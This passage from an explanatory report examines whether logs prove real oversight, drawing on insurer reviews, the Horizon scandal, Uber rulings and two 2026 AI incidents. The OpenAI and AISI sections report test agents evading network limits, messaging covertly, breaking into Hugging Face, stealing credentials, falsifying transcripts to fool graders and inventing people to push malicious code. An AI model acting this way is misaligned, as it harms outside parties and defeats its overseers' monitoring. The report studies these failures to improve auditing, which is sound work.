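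A long review time proves much less. If the log showed six minutes, R-06 might have spent them studying the exclusions or talking on the phone. Review times across many cases are more informative than the time spent on any one. A reviewer who spends nine seconds on a one-line claim and nine seconds on a claim with five exclusions probably isn't reading either one. Review times that rise with the difficulty of the case are somewhat better evidence of attention, though a slow reader who understands nothing could produce the same pattern.

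Hospitals have the same difficulty with electronic health records, which log each time a clinician opens or changes part of a patient's file. To estimate working time from these entries, an analyst has to decide how long a pause still counts as work. Suppose a doctor clicks at 10:00, 10:02 and 10:09. An analyst who excludes pauses longer than five minutes would count two minutes of work, while one who sets the limit at ten minutes would count nine. During the seven-minute pause, the doctor may have been reading the file, examining the patient or getting coffee.

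An observer with a stopwatch can test which limit comes closest to the truth. But even a log that matched the stopwatch perfectly would measure only the time the doctor spent working with the record. The observer can't see whether the doctor was thinking during that time.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The best-known dispute about review time concerns the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks whether the patient's diagnosis is one for which Cigna accepts the treatment. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed off denials of the mismatches in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than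 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials would take Cigna's doctors about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings.

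Policyholders sued Cigna in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

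If the 1.2-second average is right, the doctors can't have read each patient's file. Cigna's account is still just possible, since a doctor could check one combination of test and diagnosis against the policy and then apply the result to 50 identical claims. To test that explanation, an auditor would need to know whether the batches contained identical claims and how often a doctor took one out. ProPublica's figures cover only denials, so an auditor couldn't use them to work out how often the doctors disagreed with the system.

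The litigation has not settled any of this. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. It allowed three of the six plaintiffs to pursue claims that the use of PxDx breached Cigna's duties to them and violated California law. The other three could not pursue these claims because Cigna had found no PxDx denial letters for them and they offered no evidence to the contrary. As Courthouse News pointed out, a ruling on a motion to dismiss does not decide the merits.

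By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the plaintiffs were due to ask the court on 29 October 2026 to let them represent a wider group. The two sides have agreed to coordinate with a similar case in Connecticut.

Appeals offer another check on the doctors, because someone else reviews the denial. ProPublica later reported figures from a congressional committee on Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on the public Medicare scheme. Members appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded. Appeals therefore overturned about 16% of all the refusals, and nobody knows how many of the unappealed ones would also have been overturned. These refusals were also separate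 from the PxDx denials, of which Cigna expected patients to appeal only 5%.

### How reviewers adapt

Once reviewers know what the insurer measures, they can meet the target without exercising more judgement.

| Measure | What a reviewer might do | How an auditor might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reject a few harmless drafts each week | An expert finds that the rejected drafts were correct |
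| Review time | Leave drafts open while doing other work | Times do not vary with the difficulty of the claim |
| Seeded errors | Learn what planted drafts look like and warn colleagues | The reviewer catches far more planted errors than real ones |
| Second review | Refuse anything doubtful | More correct drafts go back to policyholders as refusals |
| First answer | Type "covered" every time | The first answers are no better than a fixed guess |

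Managers may use review times to hurry their staff. ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors received monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases.

Measuring reviewers can also improve their behaviour. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. The insurer should therefore tell reviewers that it tests them, but keep the planted cases secret and change them regularly.

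### Evidence from people who review AI output

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of weakening review in the public records of code changes from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. Programmers usually ask a colleague to review a change before adding it to a project, and the project's website records who reviewed it and any comments on particular lines.

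For changes with no detected AI use, the share reviewed by a human stayed at about 80%, while comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their early-2024 level. For changes with detected AI use, comments fell to 36% of that level. A manager who counted only recorded reviews of the first group would have missed the drop in comments.

But falling comment rates do not prove that reviewers pay less attention. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in 2024. A reviewer who wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code would leave only 35% as many per line. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as ever, though each line still gets less discussion. AI-written code might also need fewer comments, or programmers might correct it in conversation with the AI before asking a colleague to review it. Bodkin and colleagues treat these measures as hints about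 where to look.

Bodkin and colleagues cite a study by McIntosh and colleagues (2014) of three large software projects, in which participation in code review predicted how many defects turned up after release. The insurer needs this kind of link between its log and its mistakes, but the study predates AI-written code by years.

Recent experiments suggest that working with AI can weaken the skills that reviewers need. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. The participants were learners, so the results may not apply to an experienced claims handler. Ghanem cites a controlled study by Perry and colleagues (2023) in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were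 more likely to believe it was secure. An auditor might therefore learn very little from confidence ratings that reviewers enter on the review screen.

### Asking reviewers to explain

Since activity records are indirect evidence, Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding in person. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of AI research or software and question the people responsible for it at short notice. They must explain the design, how the code behaves and what the results mean, without help from an AI. They don't have to explain the inner workings of a model that nobody understands. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem.

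The method has not yet had a real trial. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance (1 − 0.9²²) of finding at least one failure if 10% of the work would fail an audit. They estimate it would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150. The pilot would also test whether measures such as comment rates predict gaps in understanding.

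A much smaller version would suit the insurer. An auditor could pick three of R-06's approvals from that morning and ask why each claim was covered and what would have changed the answer. If R-06 could not name the exclusion that mattered in q-7316, that would be stronger evidence than nine seconds in a log. The auditor would have to ask soon after the decision, because by December R-06 would have forgotten the case or could have studied the file. Even a good explanation would show only that R-06 understands the claim when asked, since R-06 might have worked it out during the interview.

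### AI models as reviewers

Some organisations have one AI model review another's work, and the reviewing model's log looks much like a person's. Researchers can test models far more cheaply than people, so there is more direct evidence on what affects models' decisions, though none of it shows how R-06 would behave.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave five models restaurant recommendations to accept or reject. Half the recommendations were wrong, and the evidence against them was always visible. The researchers varied the trace, an account of how the recommending model had supposedly checked its work. With no trace, the reviewing models rejected 99.3% of the wrong recommendations and 39% of the correct ones. With the most elaborate trace, they rejected all of the wrong ones and 60% of the correct ones.

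In the formula, f rose by 21 percentage points while d barely moved. The override rate rose from about 69% to 80%, which a manager might have mistaken for stricter and better oversight. Most of the effect came from three models with public weights, while two of Anthropic's models changed much less. One model was almost exactly as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one. Chen and colleagues did not test hard-to-see errors, so an elaborate trace might still hide them.

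Longer records of the review itself did not reliably help either. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) asked two fairly small models to review proposals and replace any that broke a rule or were not the best option. When they also had to record an extra figure about their recommendation, one model chose the best option in 17 of 288 cases, down from 23. The other chose it in 34, up from 24, but broke the binding rule more often.

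In a further test, Ali let the models keep a proposal, replace it or escalate it. Both models copied all the required evidence into the record correctly. One nevertheless replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. The other kept all 48, but also kept 19 of the 48 proposals that broke the rule. An auditor who checked only whether the evidence fields were accurate would have passed both models.

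Agreement between models is also weak evidence of a correct answer. In Yorke's experiment, 1,199 questions had complete results. For 191 of them, all eight set-ups chose the same topic as each other but a different one from the human coders. If the insurer used a second copy of the assistant to review R-06's approvals again, the copy could easily repeat the original mistake.

### A trial that would compare the indicators

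Nobody has yet established which entries in a reviewer's log best predict whether the reviewer catches errors. A trial could determine this, and an insurer with several offices could run much of it during ordinary work.

Each reviewer would handle a normal queue containing 30 planted errors modelled on the assistant's past mistakes. The review screen would record the override rate, the time spent on each draft, the documents opened, the reasons given and, for some drafts, a first answer. Experts who had seen neither the assistant's drafts nor the reviewers' decisions would re-review a random sample so the researchers could compare planted errors with real ones. The researchers would test how well each indicator predicted the share of errors a reviewer caught.

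The number of reviewers matters more than the number of drafts. A trial needs about 85 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between, for example, documents opened and errors caught. It would need rather more in practice, because 30 planted errors give only a rough estimate of each reviewer's catch rate.

The trial should also assign working conditions at random. Some reviewers would see the assistant's answer first and others would record their own answer first. Some would approve every draft, while others would spend the same total time carefully checking a sample. Ghanem predicts that seeing the machine's answer first makes people share more of its errors, and that at high volume, checking a sample catches more errors than approving every item. He reports no experiment of his own on either prediction.

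Finally, the researchers should tell half the reviewers which indicators they are recording. If opening the policy documents predicts caught errors only among reviewers who don't know it is being recorded, an insurer could not rely on that indicator for long, because its staff would soon find out that it was recorded.

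## Whether anyone acted on what was recorded

Suppose the insurer runs such a trial, learns that reviewers who never open the policy documents miss most mistakes, and programs its log to send an alert about those reviewers. In October, it sends one about R-06. If the alert goes to a mailbox nobody reads, R-06 will carry on as before, even though the insurer has a complete and accurate record of the warning.

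This record does not prove oversight, and it would probably hurt the insurer in a dispute. People who favour complete records can fairly reply that an investigator could use it to find out what the insurer might have known. An alert that somebody reads and dismisses is harder to judge, because deciding not to act can be good oversight if the reasons are good.

### The warnings at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. They could install software from a package store inside OpenAI's network, and they misused that server to leave one another messages and to reach the internet despite their network restrictions.

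The timeline below comes mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the date Hugging Face shut the agents out. Times are in UTC.

| Event on record | When a person saw it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May: first message between agents. 26 May: agents reach the internet through the package store | Around 26 May, an internal team | None reported |
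| 26 June: agents gain administrator access to the store. 27 June: monitoring tool raises an alert | 27 June, on-call staff | They investigated and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 July: the store fails. 5 July: another alert | 5 July, incident responders | They took the store offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July: agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | No sighting reported | None reported |
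| 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face discovered it; no sighting at OpenAI reported | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July, 12:03: alert about unusual activity linked to the store | 19 July, hour not given | OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July: Hugging Face credentials found among the agents' files | 20 July, OpenAI's responders | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies connected their investigations |

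The alert of 27 June was for a port sweep, a scan that shows which services on a network will answer. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package store to leave each other messages and as a route into the network. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff then advised against stopping the run, though signs of hacking are easy to mistake for expected behaviour in a test of hacking skill.

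When the store failed a week later, what these responders had learned had not reached the leaders responsible for incident response, who did not know about the message board or what it meant for agents to be talking to one another. OpenAI repaired the flaw the agents had used, removed a shared credential and let the tests resume. The repair seemed to work at first, as three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but the agents were back on the internet at 12:06 a.m. on 8 July. A log entry showing that a fix worked is therefore weak evidence that it still works two days later, especially when the agents are looking for a way round it.

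OpenAI reports no alert of its own during the attack. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in the agents' files and that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI then realised its own part in the attack, a connection that depended on Hugging Face's records.

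The agents' transcripts contained much clearer warning signs than a port sweep. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." But OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, not research runs like these. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did so.

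### Whether an earlier alarm would have helped

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. The company, which was the audited party, claims that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The METR and Redwood investigators did not check this claim, because OpenAI's remedies were outside their scope and they had not seen its report before publication.

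The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed what they were doing. But OpenAI does not say which action would have set off the alarm or how many false alarms the system raises. The company also expanded the system after the attack, when its staff knew what to look for.

Even if the claim is right, a page to the security team would not by itself have stopped the attack. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came at 04:38 on 11 July, so the hypothetical alarm would have sounded by early on 10 July. People investigated the real alarm of 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and had enough time to prevent the attack, but they made the wrong decision.

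OpenAI's new rule for responders may therefore matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the responders knew the port sweep was real, so under this rule they would presumably have had to pause the run. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

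The rule will be hard to follow if most alarms are false. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If there were 20,000 and the monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have to deal with 20 false alarms. Each could interrupt expensive research, so staff would soon feel pressure to dismiss alarms quickly. To check whether the rule works, an auditor should ask for the dismissed alarms and the reasons for dismissing them.

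The last alert in the table is better evidence that speed matters. It came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs five hours and 34 minutes later. By then, the agents had stolen tokens that led to 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials (14:43), taken control of the machine beneath their container (15:59) and created an administrator account (16:48). If staff had stopped every run by 12:33, they would probably have prevented all three actions.

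### Six days inside OpenAI

Everything in the table about what OpenAI's staff saw and decided comes from OpenAI. The three outside investigators, two employed by METR and one by Redwood, spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July. The seven agreed questions covered the models, their instructions and their behaviour. How well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how OpenAI investigated the attack were out of scope.

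The missed alerts remain almost unexamined. The period under investigation formally included 27 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before the package store was rebuilt on 6 July. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from the days between.

Wijk and colleagues could establish much more about the agents. From the transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, they concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Nearly all of these conclusions rest on data that OpenAI selected and provided, so the researchers tested whether the data was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one.

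The first result was poor. OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, which its own larger version of the check suggested covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, including some they already had. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and another six to a likely author. They estimate the final set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

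The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site, but the extra visits changed their findings. They did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. An earlier automated search for deception had missed this.

OpenAI had shut down the research model responsible for most of the attack, so the investigators could not question it. They also could not collect data directly from OpenAI's systems. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them, mostly from clock readings that agents happened to encounter, and checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

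The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators did not catch any of them lying but are not confident that they would have noticed if one had.

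OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning and commented on structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. They admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

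A critic could object that a company that picks the dates, supplies the evidence and redacts the report still controls its own audit. The objection is right about the missed alerts, because the investigators had no mandate to ask who had dismissed them or why. It is weaker about the agents' behaviour, because the investigators found that their data was incomplete, obtained much more of it, and published findings that were unflattering to OpenAI.

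OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings. It doesn't say which ones, so their work does little to help readers judge the second and third columns of the table.

### Transcripts that the agents had falsified

The agents had falsified tool calls or outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. Their search missed some cases, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher, and they can't rule out subtler falsification. The agents wanted to fool an automated grader rather than a human reader, as far as their reasoning shows.

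OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That is difficult to reconcile with the altered output in the transcripts it gave the investigators. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, but neither explains the discrepancy. The new monitoring system examines the agents' actions as well as their reasoning, but if it reads a record that agents can falsify, it may miss the activity it is meant to detect.

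The message board's contents are open to a similar doubt. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator control of the systems that ran the board. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but they could not rule it out. The secrets that agents read on 19 July also included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not mention any use of them, but an auditor would still want a copy of the alerts stored where the agents could not reach it.

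### An hour at AISI and 84 days in Australia

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, responded much faster to an incident of its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on the morning of 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that the agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

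That hour covers only the response. The agents' unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so some had gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI later counted 19 such actions, including attempts to deceive real people, in 10 of 122 runs. The test had no live monitoring, and AISI's general security monitoring caught the Tor traffic only after the fact. Because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, an agent that hadn't used Tor might have continued for longer.

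In those three days, people outside AISI did more to prevent harm than AISI's logging did. The project's maintainer refused the malicious code, although the agent had invented several people to argue for it. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but this finding too comes from the party being audited. AISI plans a review by METR, but the two were still discussing its scope when AISI published its report.

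AISI's staff also had an easier decision than OpenAI's staff had on 27 June, because a malicious change to a stranger's software is plainly outside a test, while a port sweep inside OpenAI's own network could be part of one. AISI still deserves credit for stopping all related tests before it knew how far the problem went.

At the other extreme, the Australian government was told on 10 September 2026 about access to the portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, that had occurred 84 days earlier, on 18 June. To work out what went wrong, an investigator also needs the date on which somebody first knew of the access. If the organisation responsible discovered it on 9 September, its monitoring failed but it reported promptly. If it discovered the access on 19 June, its monitoring worked well, but the people who received the warning delayed passing it on.

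### What a record of a response must contain

An auditor needs at least five facts about each alert: what set it off, who received it, when they saw it, what they decided and what happened as a result. The published accounts of the OpenAI and AISI alerts cover these facts unevenly.

| Fact | OpenAI, 27 June | AISI, 28 July |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Port sweep in the research network | Data leaving through Tor |
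| Recipient | On-call response staff | Security team, then the team running the test |
| Time | Date only | Morning; review began within minutes |
| Decision | No need to stop the run; reasons not given | Stop all related tests |
| Effect | Agents kept their access, and the store failed on 4 July | All runs ended within an hour |

The recipient should be a person with the authority to stop the system. OpenAI's on-call staff "advised", so it is unclear who made the decision. The record should also show any later handover, because some of OpenAI's responders knew about the message board in June, but its incident leaders did not know about it in July. When an incident affects outsiders, as at Hugging Face, they should be recipients too.

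The log needs separate times for when an alert is raised, delivered, opened and acted on. Suppose the insurer's monitor detects at 09:00 that the assistant has begun to approve burst-heater claims that clause 4.3 excludes. The alert reaches the claims manager's mailbox at 09:01, she opens it at 11:40, and she orders a halt at 11:50. If the log held only the first and last times, she would appear to have taken nearly three hours to decide, when she took ten minutes and the alert sat unread for more than two and a half hours. The insurer could fix that delay by telephoning her instead of sending an email.

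A log needs separate entries for a decision and its effect, as in AIREP. An effect can also occur without a decision, as seems to have happened during the attack on Hugging Face. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board, including all the main coordinators, stopped at once. An auditor who saw only this might conclude that OpenAI had intervened. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why the agents stopped, and OpenAI reports no decision to stop them that day.

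The insurer should check the payment system to see whether payments stopped, rather than rely on the manager's note that she had halted them. It should check again after a few days. It should also keep the alert record for as long as the decisions it concerns can be disputed, which may be longer than its monitoring system keeps data.

The record of a dismissed alert needs the same five facts, plus the reason for the dismissal. "Port sweep is part of the test; the agents cannot leave this network" would have been a useful entry on 27 June, because a colleague could have checked whether the agents were able to leave the network.

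### Testing whether faster alerts change outcomes

Comparing past incidents will not settle whether responding faster reduces damage. Staff respond fastest to the alerts that look worst, so quick responses may be associated with more damage even if they reduce it. Published incidents are also a poor sample, since companies rarely publicize an alert that led to a prompt stop and no harm.

OpenAI's counterfactual would be fairly easy to test. An outside team could run the current monitor on the stored transcripts from 8 to 11 July and report when the first alarm sounded. The team would also have to run it on several thousand ordinary transcripts to count false alarms. A fairer test would use an incident that the monitor's designers had not studied, such as AISI's, if AISI agreed to share its records.

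This would show when an alarm would have sounded, but not how people would have responded. To test their response, a company could hold drills in a sealed copy of its test environment, with imitation outside services. A program would act out a break-in step by step, and the on-call staff would receive the alert in the usual way without knowing it was a drill. In half the drills, chosen at random, the alert would go out at once, and in the other half it would go out four hours later. The researchers would record how far the program got before somebody stopped it.

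About 42 drills with a late alert and 42 with an early one would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the program got beyond its first machine in 60% of the late-alert drills and 30% of the early-alert drills. The company should also vary the rule that staff follow, so that in some drills the test continues unless somebody stops it, and in others it stops unless somebody shows within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Testing whether alert speed matters more under one rule than the other would take roughly four times as many drills. But if early alerts made little difference when the test continued by default, a company would do better to change the default than to buy a faster monitor.

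## How courts and auditors treat a system's own account

Defaults also matter after the event. If the log for one hour in September is missing, or if the insurer's log is the only record, an auditor or a judge still has to reach a result, and that result will favour somebody. Accountants have dealt with this problem for far longer than AI engineers, because the books they examine always belong to the company under audit.

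### What auditors do with a company's own figures

ISA 315, the international standard on identifying risks of misstatement in a company's accounts, distinguishes between occurrence (the recorded events really happened) and completeness (nothing is missing). Auditors use this distinction to decide where to look. A company that wants to seem profitable is tempted to invent sales and leave out debts, so its auditor worries about occurrence for sales and completeness for debts. The insurer would like its log to contain many human reviews and few unapproved payments, so its auditor should suspect that some recorded reviews never happened and that some payments were not recorded.

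Another standard, ISA 500, covers information that the audited company produced, such as a list of unpaid invoices. The auditor has to evaluate whether it is reliable enough for the purpose and, where necessary, obtain evidence that it is accurate and complete. Before relying on a sample from an insurer's report of 392 approvals and 8 overrides, the auditor would check that the report counts the right entries, and then compare those entries with something the claims department did not write. Under ISA 580, a signed assurance from the managers would not be sufficient evidence on its own.

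ISAE 3000 covers assurance on matters other than past financial results, and a claim about oversight could be one of them. Practitioners check beforehand that they can obtain the evidence. If some is still missing and the gap could matter, they qualify their conclusion or decline to give one. Either outcome hurts the company, which was paying for a clean report to show its customers.

Zhao and colleagues borrow this structure for claims about AI agents but leave out materiality, the principle that auditors can disregard errors too small to influence a reader's decisions. Under their rule, one unapproved email contradicts the claim about March, while a financial auditor might disregard one small error among thousands of entries. Their rule makes sense where a single email or payment can do serious harm, though few large operators could meet it for long.

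### The records that convicted subpostmasters

The clearest test of a system's logs as proof came in the English criminal courts. From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon recorded more cash than a branch held, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often prosecuted. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) writes that more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015 were reportedly based on Horizon.

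Fujitsu kept an audit trail for Horizon, an archive of each branch's transactions with safeguards against later changes. The Post Office could request extracts, but in many prosecutions it never did. The extracts could also mislead anyone who took them at face value.

In 2015, a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland entered a transfer of £8,000 in cash on Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The screen did not clear, and each time she pressed the key again, Horizon recorded another £8,000. Her accounts ended up £24,000 short. The extra entries were unaltered, but they failed the test auditors call occurrence, which is whether a recorded transaction took place, because the cash had never moved.

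In 2012, Horizon automatically reversed a bill payment at another branch, Lepton, after a communications failure. The data that the Post Office normally used made it look as if the subpostmaster had reversed it. Helen Rose, a Post Office investigator, warned in 2013 that colleagues could misinterpret such data when giving evidence in prosecutions. The amount was small, but a court deciding whether someone stole money needs to know whether a person or a program made an entry.

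Fujitsu's staff could remotely change branch accounts in the Post Office's Horizon system, which the Post Office denied for years. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, testified that he and his colleagues had done so without the subpostmasters' knowledge, and Fujitsu's own witnesses eventually had to accept much of his evidence. In the first version of Horizon, a transaction that Fujitsu inserted could look as though someone had entered it at the branch counter. Fujitsu's log of staff with special access rights began only in October 2009, and until July 2015 it recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did.

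In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser gave the Horizon Issues judgment in the civil case that 555 claimants brought against the Post Office. He called the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". He found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the version introduced in 2010, though better, still contained faults that could create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete data in branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

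Much of the evidence against Horizon came from Fujitsu's own files, especially its log of known errors and its engineers' fault reports, which the Post Office had resisted handing over. An operator's records are far more convincing when they count against it, because it had no reason to invent them. The insurer's auditor should therefore ask for the fault reports on the logging software as well as the log.

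A log that is nearly always right can still be wrong quite often in the cases that reach a court. The Post Office's expert had argued that faults were so rare that they were unlikely to explain any particular shortfall, but the number of accounts also matters. A network of 12,000 branches produces 144,000 monthly accounts a year. If a fault creates a false shortfall in one account in 10,000, there would be about 14 false shortfalls every year, all of them in the small group of accounts that investigators examine.

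### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to limit when a court could admit a statement in a computer's document. *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, in Solicitors Journal, explains that the party relying on the statement had to show that the computer had been operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the statement inaccurate.

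The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, consulted in 1995 on dropping this requirement. According to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*, the Post Office's lawyers supported dropping it because they found it "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that this left a presumption from case law, under which courts assume that a computer was working properly until somebody produces evidence that it was not.

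EMM Legal's *‘Hard Cases Make Bad Laws’* explains that defendants can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may not have been working, and the party relying on it must then prove that it was. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* objects that a defendant is unlikely to find such evidence without access to the system. A subpostmaster had a screen and some printed reports, while Fujitsu had the error log. Under this rule, a lack of evidence of a fault counts in favour of the party that holds the fault records, so that party has good reason not to look for faults or disclose them.

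It is less clear how many convictions the presumption caused. Computer Weekly reports an average of six convictions a year in the seven years before Horizon and about 52 a year afterwards, an increase of 766%. But the repeal and Horizon came at almost the same time, and Horizon was producing false shortfalls, so these figures can't be used to separate the effect of the law from that of the software.

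A clause that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed for the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill* would bring section 69 back, but there are three practical objections. First, EMM Legal points to the enormous growth in digital material since 1984, and a rule written for a few computer printouts could now apply to every text message. Second, the old test was easy to pass. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords let a store detective who was not a computer expert confirm that the tills had been working properly. A Post Office investigator could probably have vouched for Horizon in the same way. Third, Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports the Ministry's warning that new evidence rules would not deal with deliberate failures to disclose.

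Reform has been slow. The Ministry's call for evidence opened in January 2025. In February 2026, Lord Stockwood, a minister, said work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. On 10 March, the House of Lords was still debating an amendment on the subject. In Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), one peer calls it absurd that the law still presumes computer evidence is reliable, and asks for changes to the rules of both civil and criminal procedure.

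### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal resolved a similar doubt against the operator, Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Some of the drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them. If the decisions were solely automated, the GDPR entitled the drivers to meaningful information about the logic behind them.

Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious patterns, and that specialists in Kraków then investigated and two of them had to agree before it deactivated a driver's account. A lower court accepted this explanation in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not. Uber had described a procedure but had not shown what the employees assessed in these cases, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding. The court concluded that the human involvement was not much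 more than symbolic.

The two courts reached opposite results mainly because the first accepted Uber's description and the second expected Uber to prove it. The Kraków staff may have investigated carefully. If they did, Uber lost because it could not prove what they had done, which is a strong practical reason to keep records of reviewers' work.

In a companion ruling on drivers' access to their data, the court also refused to let Uber rely on trade secrets to withhold all explanation of its automated decisions. Uber faced a penalty of €4,000 for each day it failed to comply with the order about the dismissals. In October 2023, the district court found it owed €584,000 for 146 days of noncompliance.

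The insurer would have trouble if a court examined q-7316 in this way. It could produce the account name R-06, a nine-second interval and a blank reason. To persuade the Amsterdam judges, it would need R-06's training record, the clauses R-06 opened, and perhaps a note of what R-06 had considered. Other European courts do not have to follow the Amsterdam rulings, but the GDPR requires every company it covers to be able to demonstrate compliance with its basic principles.

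### How American courts admit a log

An American federal court would treat entries in the insurer's log differently depending on whether a person or a machine produced them. The hearsay rule, which excludes many statements made outside court, covers only statements by people. A timestamp from the review screen is therefore not hearsay, but a reason typed by R-06 would be hearsay if the insurer offered it to prove that R-06 had weighed the exclusions.

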